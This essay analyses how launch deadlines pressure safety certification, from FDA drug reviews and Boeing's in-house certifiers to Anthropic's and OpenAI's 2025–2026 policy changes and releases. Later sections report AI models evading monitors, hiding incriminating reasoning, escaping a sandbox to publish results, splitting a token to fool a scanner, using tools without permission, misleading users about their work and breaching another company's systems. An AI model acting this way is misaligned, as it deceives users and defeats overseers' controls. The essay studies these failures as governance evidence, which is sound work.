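The revised percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about 1% of the time. But the size of the effect depends on a small number of drugs, and the two sides couldn't agree on how to count them. They must also have defined "near the deadline" differently, since only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised data fell into that group, while Throckmorton put the vast majority there.

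Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more data. They first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting, relative to a common baseline. These are their estimates for ordinary drugs:

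| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain if reviews just happen to take about a year. The drop after the 10-month deadline wasn't statistically significant, but for the most important drugs the approval rate rose eightfold between months four and six, then fell almost twelvefold by month eight.

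Carpenter and colleagues then studied the safety of 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began. They allowed for the disease each drug treated, how many drugs for that disease already existed, whether the FDA had given the drug priority, and the maker's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a serious new warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times.

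They suggest that the damage occurs late in the review. By then the reviewers may have settled the main scientific questions, but they still have to agree on the label warnings and a plan for managing the risks, which get less attention when time is short. They also point out that an agency faces quick and certain consequences for missing a deadline, while the consequences of a bad approval are uncertain and may take years to appear. A certifier at an AI company is in much the same position.

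The most obvious alternative explanation is that reviewers can approve clearly safe drugs early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline may be riskier to begin with. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the comparison group also included drugs that missed the deadline, which were presumably hard to assess too. But a statistical adjustment can't account for everything a reviewer knew about a drug.

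Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli went further in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and allowing for those explanations, they found that the link between time limits and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli wasn't neutral, since he was an FDA economist who had argued the agency's side in 2008, but Carpenter was also defending his own earlier result.

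*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar problem around dates that no law had set. It showed that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. But the FDA's formal review deadlines didn't drive the effect, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, which doesn't fit easily with Carpenter's explanation. An FDA spokesperson said that before the 1992 law, almost 40% of approvals came in December, and that approvals had been more spread out since.

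There is strong evidence that deadlines make decisions bunch together, but only suggestive evidence that the bunched decisions are worse. Researchers still disagree about which deadlines are responsible. Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines could have done more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

For AI, the drug studies are most useful as a warning about outside certification. FDA reviewers earn nothing when a drug goes on sale, yet a deadline may still have affected their judgement. A government that let an AI regulator block launches might also set a time limit on its reviews, to keep companies from waiting indefinitely, and that limit could create a similar problem.

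The studies can't show how much damage a one-week test does. An FDA review lasts for months and draws on clinical trials, so the reviewers are usually deciding whether the last few doubts have been resolved. OpenAI's testers had to collect much of their evidence in the same week they assessed it.

Another difference is that the FDA's review period starts when a company submits its application, so a company that submits late gets its answer late. OpenAI's launch date for GPT-4o stayed the same however long the model took to finish. If the hypothetical company has a fixed launch date and its builders overrun by four days, a planned ten-day test shrinks to six days. If the company instead guarantees its testers ten days after they receive the finished safeguards, the launch slips by four days and the test stays the same length. This rule wouldn't remove the pressure to pass, but it would stop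 earlier delays from shortening the test.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aircraft certification is closer to safety checks at AI companies, because some of the certifiers work for the company that makes the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing design fully, so Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). These employees are supposed to be independent of the managers who want to sell the plane.

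In 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 Max, an internal review found that about a third of the employees in this unit were concerned about interference. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Two 737 Max planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The official investigations attribute the crashes to more than certifiers giving in to pressure. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, a safety system tied to both crashes. Even an honest certifier can't judge a danger without the relevant information. The same report raised questions about whether Boeing employees working for the FAA had faced undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

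The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance and procedures had limitations, according to HSToday. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the crashes on technical design flaws, mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, production pressure and weak oversight. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the plane complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, since two compliant planes had crashed. An AI company could likewise complete every test in its policy and still release a dangerous model.

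Reports of pressure continued after the crashes. In an FAA survey between May and July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacion al Dia (2021). Boeing replied that it took the matter very seriously and was working to protect the unit's independence. The 35% is close to the figure from Boeing's own 2016 survey, but the two surveys may have asked different questions of different people, so the similar results don't show that conditions stayed the same.

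Fines may have been too small to change much. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases, both involving allegations that it had unduly pressured or interfered with certifiers, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The hypothetical AI company would earn that much in about three hours. A 2020 law allows the FAA to impose larger penalties.

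Congress also ordered a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024, weeks after a door panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight (Fortune, 2024). The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Their report to the FAA describes a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. Some of the in-house certifiers doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. That October, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA still had trouble handling allegations of undue pressure, in this case within Boeing's manufacturing.

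This is better evidence of pressure than the reports about OpenAI, because official investigators could ask for documents and question people systematically, while reporters had to rely on whoever would talk to them. But it mostly measures how employees felt. A certifier can feel pressured and still refuse approval, and nobody has counted how many approvals would have been refusals without the pressure.

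Boeing's certifiers also apply government rules on behalf of a regulator that can survey them and penalise their employer. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI apply standards that their own companies wrote, and their executives make the final decision. The staff are therefore probably more exposed to pressure than Boeing's certifiers, though an AI company with a strong safety culture might still pressure its staff less than Boeing did.

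Restructuring the management of Boeing's in-house certifiers does seem to have helped. The expert panel found that it had reduced the opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. An AI company could make a similar change without waiting for a regulator. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide when to launch also appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The board's safety committee could make those appointments instead, so that advisers who asked for another week of testing wouldn't need the leaders whose launch they had delayed to reappoint them.

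## Whether the standard gives way when safeguards are late

If a company's model is ready before its safeguards are, the company can change the standard that the safeguards have to meet without changing the tests. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

### The footnote about insiders

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model's weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote limited what Anthropic promised about employees, and Anthropic later changed that footnote.

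| | Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic would protect against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", meaning people without access to systems that process model weights |
| Whom it left out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All state-compromised insiders, and anyone who has access to those systems or can request it |

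The new standard doesn't cover an engineer who works with the weights and decides to sell a copy with no government involved, though the old one seems to. But the old standard's phrase "most insider risk" was vague, and Anthropic could have argued that it met that standard by preventing theft by the many employees who never work with the weights.

Anthropic's public log called the change "a minor revision", but how minor it was depends on how many people can get access. Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders didn't know this number, and that Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If it meant any system that lets staff work on the weights other than through a restricted interface, he thought the exemption might cover a large share of technical staff. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder, but the new wording exempts everyone who can request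 temporary access, whether or not they request it.

Exempting more people also weakens protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of falling for a particular attack. The attackers then have a 22% chance of getting at least one account if 50 people have access, and a 92% chance if 500 do. They would still have to get past other controls, such as the second approval.

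Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. For biological weapons, it mainly feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also thought that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little risk. For models that can automate AI research, it feared that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without a theft.

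Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about biology, though he noted that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and copies could then spread. He rejected the argument about AI research, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own progress. He is probably right that the AI research argument is weaker, and Anthropic didn't need it for Opus 4, which required ASL-3 only because of the weapons threshold. The company could have narrowed the standard for that threshold and left it unchanged for AI research.

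### Had Anthropic already broken the old rule?

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had violated its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company determined that it couldn't rule out a model having reached the threshold, even before launch. If Anthropic made that determination before 14 May, and its protections met only the weaker standard, it was violating the policy until the new wording took effect. Greenblatt asked why else the company would have changed the standard.

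If Anthropic had missed the security standard under version 2.1, delaying the launch might not have been enough. It would have needed a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and would have had to delete the weights if it couldn't do that. It would also have had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

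Greenblatt listed three ways in which Anthropic might have complied all along:

- It had temporary protections that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, and it deleted any copies of the weights held elsewhere.
- A late security review, which the policy didn't require, found a weakness, and Anthropic used temporary protections until it changed the rule.
- It decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, which would have left at most eight days before the launch.

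He hoped the last explanation was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic had made a major safety finding very late. Delaying the finding until the standard was lower would be even worse.

The staff disagreement Karnofsky described suggests another possibility, that Anthropic thought it was settling an ambiguity. But he considered the stricter reading unrealistic, so Anthropic may have clarified and relaxed the rule in the same edit.

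Anthropic has admitted breaches before. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it listed four shortfalls, including tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Another set of tests hadn't been designed to show the required safety margin, and Anthropic responded by dropping the fixed margin from the policy. Critics could see both the shortfall and the new rule. But in the May 2025 log entry, Anthropic didn't say whether it had met the old wording or when it had made its finding about Opus 4, so outsiders can't tell whether Greenblatt's suspicion was right.

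He didn't think the immediate danger was great, and he thought other companies had made worse security commitments. His main concern was that the public had to take Anthropic's word for its compliance.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company hadn't done so.

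An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date because the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to those thresholds, and that these were still missing.

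Each side was partly right. By May 2025, Anthropic had described a weapons capability that it expected to require ASL-4 and had concluded that Opus 4 didn't need that level of protection. But it hadn't described the ASL-4 safeguards in detail, saying only that it would add more information later.

Anthropic had also withdrawn the promise about evaluations on 31 March, 52 days before the launch. It explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reasonable argument about how to organise a policy, but a less convincing reason to drop the warning tests, since Anthropic could have written tests for each threshold without grouping the thresholds into levels.

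It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic broke a promise, as Obsolete charged. The promise was originally due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model. If Anthropic was already training Opus 4 on 31 March, which seems likely given the model's release in May, it may have missed the deadline before it withdrew the promise. But it adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 only as a precaution, so it could argue that the deadline had never arrived.

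The two sides also disagreed about how open Anthropic had been. The policy's changelog recorded the decision clearly. The summary on Anthropic's website mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Obsolete later corrected its article to note that a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed the change. "Quietly" fairly describes the summary, but anyone who read the whole policy could see the decision.

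### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The May 2025 footnote came up again when Oliver Habryka questioned Anthropic's security at its cloud providers. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights are there. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that such a team could get physical access to the machines if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it to steal Claude. Computers are extremely hard to protect from someone who can physically tamper with them, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise.

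Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton then added by email that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Karnofsky also said the change put this threat outside the policy.

Habryka objected that people would normally take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky had found a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support his broader reading. Habryka had asked five to fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. The policy gives Habryka some support, because it dealt with partners' data centres in a separate clause, which required Anthropic to document how models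 there would meet the same criteria.

They also disagreed about what "access" meant. Habryka thought the broad reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But Anthropic had defined the exempt group by access to *systems that process* the weights, which could include someone who can reach the machine but isn't permitted to see what is on it. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

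As Habryka replied, if Karnofsky's meaning is right, Anthropic has to protect against a data-centre executive who lacks authorised access. Anthropic could still be complying if theft by such an executive would be difficult enough, which Karnofsky thought likely but wasn't confident about. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the security arrangements, and Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

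Even Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at only about 6%. He didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and cared more about whether its policy meant anything. The dispute is good evidence that the May footnote was a poor rule, because months later a senior employee who had worked on the policy couldn't explain a key phrase in the footnote.

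Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording. Since rewriting the policy in 2026, Anthropic no longer lists the attackers for this level. It recommends that developers guard against individuals and fairly small teams, with precautions against "opportunistic theft". This is closer to the threat Karnofsky had in mind, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic met its 2025 standard.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

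OpenAI revised its own Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Under *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a model's release depends on three tracked categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, which was a tracked category when OpenAI released GPT-4o, is no longer included.

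OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its rules against using its products for influence operations and its work on labelling AI-generated content. Mowshowitz quotes these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds them entirely unpersuasive.

OpenAI's reason is consistent with its definition, because it is hard to trace harm on that scale to a persuasive chatbot. Persuasion can also do good. Fortune (2025) cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. But rules about how customers use a product apply once the model is on sale, whereas the old release gate could have kept a very persuasive model off the market.

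The timing invites suspicion because OpenAI had already dealt with conflicting persuasion results for GPT-4o. But the old rule would have blocked o3 only if OpenAI had rated it "high", and there is no public sign that it would have. OpenAI may have removed the category because it had come to think the category was badly chosen, or because it expected the category to cause trouble later. Its internal forecasts for persuasion might show which.

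OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's 2026 account of its legal compliance, covers a related risk, harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations. This suggests that persuasion can belong in a framework for serious AI risks, though it doesn't restore the old release gate.

### The clause about rivals

In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that critics of this clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. Anthropic already had a similar clause, but OpenAI's is stricter in two ways. OpenAI can adjust its requirements only after a rival has released such a system, while Anthropic could do so if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent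 protections. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival, which Anthropic never promised to do.

Under its clause, OpenAI can't be the first to lower its standards, but it can lower them almost to a rival's level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100, and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 30. OpenAI could lower its own to 31 and still be more protective than the rival. The only real limit would then be its promise not to meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its own leaders would judge whether it had kept that promise.

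### Correcting a bad rule or relaxing an inconvenient one

Anthropic now says it will try not to weaken its public safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is the right principle, but only the company knows its motives. Outsiders can check when a goal changed, whether the change weakened it, how much notice the company gave, whether the company could have given its reason earlier, and whether anyone independent reviewed the change.

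| Change | Days before a launch | Effect | Advance notice | Could the reason have come earlier? | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exempts more insiders | 8 (Opus 4) | Looser | No comment period | Probably | Policy required consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic drops the promise on ASL-4 tests | 52 (Opus 4) | Looser, though it also added a threshold | No comment period | Yes | Policy required consulting the trust |
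| OpenAI drops persuasion | 1 (o3) | Looser | Published the same day | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI adds the clause about rivals | 1 (o3) | Looser in some circumstances | Published the same day | Yes | Unclear |

A policy change shortly before a launch is weaker evidence than it looks that the standard gave way. If a company launches a model every 60 days and changes its policy on random dates, about 13% of the changes will come in the eight days before a launch. Companies also have a good reason to finish a new policy just before launching the first model it covers. A late change is more suspicious if the old rule would have stopped the launch. That may be true of the insider footnote, but it has not been shown for persuasion.

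Whether Anthropic is loosening or tightening its policy is easier to judge from many changes than from one. It has tightened the policy too, for example by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews in April 2026. In July it clarified that a model won't cross the AI research threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. This makes the threshold harder to reach, although Anthropic says it was always meant to capture an acceleration. This mixed record is evidence against the view that every revision is an excuse. But giving the trust more power doesn't delay a launch, so changes like that can't make up for a loosened safeguard.

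Notice of changes was poor in all four cases. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to publish changes before they took effect, but publishing them the night before would have been enough. Under the current version, it can publish them the day they take effect.

**Whether the reason was already known** counts most heavily against the insider change. Anthropic had reissued the old footnote 44 days earlier and cited no discovery since then. OpenAI could likewise have made its case against tracking persuasion when it chose the category in 2023. An innocent explanation is that people in any organisation often look closely at a rule only when they are about to apply it. But this means a company is most likely to find a rule's faults when it has most to gain from removing it.

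Independent review could have compensated for this bias. But Anthropic only had to consult the trust, and it didn't publish the trust's opinion of either change. An outside security expert could have told the public whether Anthropic met the old footnote's requirement on 13 May, without revealing how its defences worked.

On this evidence, the insider change looks more like a relaxation than a correction, though the old rule may have been bad. A company only correcting mistakes would fix rules that were too weak as readily as rules that were too strict. Greenblatt thought ASL-3 security was far too weak for models that could automate AI research, and Anthropic's edit weakened it for those models too.

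These checks work only when a standard is specific enough that a company must amend it to accept weaker safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for "High" models "super vague" because it isn't clear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards without amending the standard. Anthropic has also moved toward less specific standards, having decided that detailed lists of controls for future models are "overly rigid". If the next safeguard is late, either company may be able to lower its standard without the change appearing in a changelog.

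## Whether the launch gives way when safeguards are late

A company whose safeguards are late can also keep its standard and delay the launch, as a release gate is meant to require. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one flagship model and cancelled the next, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after launch.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it began a broad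 release of Astra as GPT-6 Astra, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

A model can count as Critical if it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writes working attacks on them without human help. The evidence on Astra was mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no further ideas. It succeeded in 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, then took another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

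OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was only "High". It chose the stricter rating, which is some evidence against the critics' prediction that borderline results will mostly be interpreted in favour of launching. It also announced the possible danger 25 days before it said the safeguards were adequate, so it can't have held the finding back until it would no longer cause a delay.

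It is less clear how long the safeguard requirement delayed the launch. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but gave no original launch date. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning, but ordinary preparation might have taken some of that time anyway.

### What the safeguards had to stop

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks, and against Astra doing harm nobody asked for. Its first defence against misuse is training the model to refuse. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten attempts would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time if the attempts were independent, so OpenAI also uses classifiers. Some of these monitor patterns inside the model and pause an answer while a second system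 checks it. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep trying.

To guard against harm that nobody requested, OpenAI relies on alignment training and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

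OpenAI tested the alignment training with a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

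The monitor has several gaps. It runs alongside the model, so harm can happen before it intervenes, and for some kinds of request it can send an alert but can't stop the task. It also depends on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI argues that Astra is nonetheless less likely to break safety restrictions. This may be right, but the monitor was meant to be a second layer of protection in case the alignment training failed.

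The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision, as the Preparedness Framework requires. Outsiders tested the safeguards, but their approval wasn't required. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then patched those jailbreaks. The searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which gave them an advantage over any outside attacker.

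Critics can point out that OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September while tests were still running. It said that day that it was performing a new wave of red-teaming, and by 3 September it reported that it had done new rounds. The work may have been nearly finished when OpenAI made the declaration.

### One model, two products

Anthropic tied sales to safeguards even more directly. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

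Without the safeguards, therefore, Anthropic could sell the model's abilities only to customers it had vetted. This is close to what Joseph described, because the people who build the classifiers allow Anthropic to sell to the larger market. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic also accepted a worse product in return for a wider release. It deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may then get answers to these requests but not to dangerous ones. The margin leaves some customers' reasonable questions unanswered, but it doesn't delay the launch.

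A company that launches this way can narrow the margin later to please those customers. That decision could matter as much as the original one, but it will probably get less attention because no launch depends on it.

### Why Fable disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The ban would also have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

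The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says this gave attackers nothing new, because every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the change Anthropic made in response.

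That change was a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

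An 18-day suspension would cost the hypothetical company $180 million, more than it would lose by delaying the launch until its safeguards are ready. But the threat of suspension encourages a company to build better safeguards only if those safeguards make suspension less likely. If Anthropic's account is right, the government suspended a well-protected model over a minor weakness. A company could conclude from this that good relations with officials matter more than another week of red-teaming.

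As part of its response, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could make suspensions less arbitrary. Under the proposal, severity depends on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could then save suspensions for the most severe jailbreaks, although the companies whose products officials would judge are helping to write the scale.

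Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The testers might then find a weakness before launch, when it is easier to fix. But if Anthropic waits for their results, a slow government review could delay the launch.

### How much pressure a partial release removes

Astra and Fable both reached ordinary customers while their most dangerous functions stayed restricted. Holding back only those functions makes waiting for safeguards much cheaper. If the dangerous function brings in 5% of the hypothetical company's revenue, holding it back from day 20 to day 35 while launching everything else costs $7.5 million. Delaying the whole launch would cost $150 million.

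By the same arithmetic, a certifier's job should be easier if the delay applies only to the restricted function. In the earlier example, 15 more days of testing paid off for the company only if an uncaught fault would cost it more than $1.5 billion. With the narrower delay, that threshold falls to $75 million.

This works only if the company can keep the function away from everyone else. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. It completed 92% through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for verified defenders. These tests suggest that the safeguards separate verified defenders from other customers well, at least when the purpose of a request isn't disguised.

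But the company can't launch the ordinary version until that separation is ready, and each day's delay puts off $9.5 million in revenue. A partial release therefore relieves most of the pressure on whoever certifies the restricted function, but not the pressure on whoever certifies the barrier around it. If the barrier is weak, anyone who gets past it can use the restricted function.

Partial release can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on its own for very long periods and gave to some of its staff. Although OpenAI had told the model to post one set of results only on the company's internal chat, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public website. Another time, it split a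 login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise the token.

OpenAI's tests hadn't covered this behaviour. It paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

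That is the best case for a staged release, because the company made further access depend on what it had learned. A company can also widen access on a timetable. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. On release day, OpenAI said it would extend access over the coming weeks to everyone it had approved for Daybreak Red, its tier for the most advanced security work.

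OpenAI could still postpone access for the next group if the first customers ran into trouble. But once a company has announced when that group will get access, anyone who objects has to argue for a delay, much as they would before an ordinary launch.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and developers had expected major announcements there. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work.

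The problem came partly from an intended improvement. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not give up easily when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In testing, it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more inclined to mislead users about what it had done. S2PMag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests.

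The two models may differ only in degree. Origo notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Citizen attributes what seem to be the same results to GPT-6.1 Astra, probably by mistake.

This is still the clearest case of a launch giving way to safeguards. OpenAI had a launch date, an audience and a model, but withdrew the model because of its own test results. It could instead have disclosed the problem in a system card as a known limitation.

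Cancelling cost OpenAI less than it might seem, however, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Suppose the hypothetical company earns $10 million a day from its current model and expects a successor to raise that to $12 million. Holding back the successor costs it $2 million a day, a fifth of what it would lose by withdrawing the current model. OpenAI can also use the underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose everything it had spent. Customers won't want to pay for an agent that misreports its own work, so in this case OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel as well as a safety reason.

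### Moving the gate to training

A release gate can't prevent harm a model does before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face breach to an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI later concluded from testing that the safeguards it was using on its public products would have prevented the breach. As with Anthropic's contractor traffic, the company had the safeguards but wasn't using them everywhere.

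OpenAI responded by delaying training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had met new security requirements, and restarted the run on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models in the monitored work.

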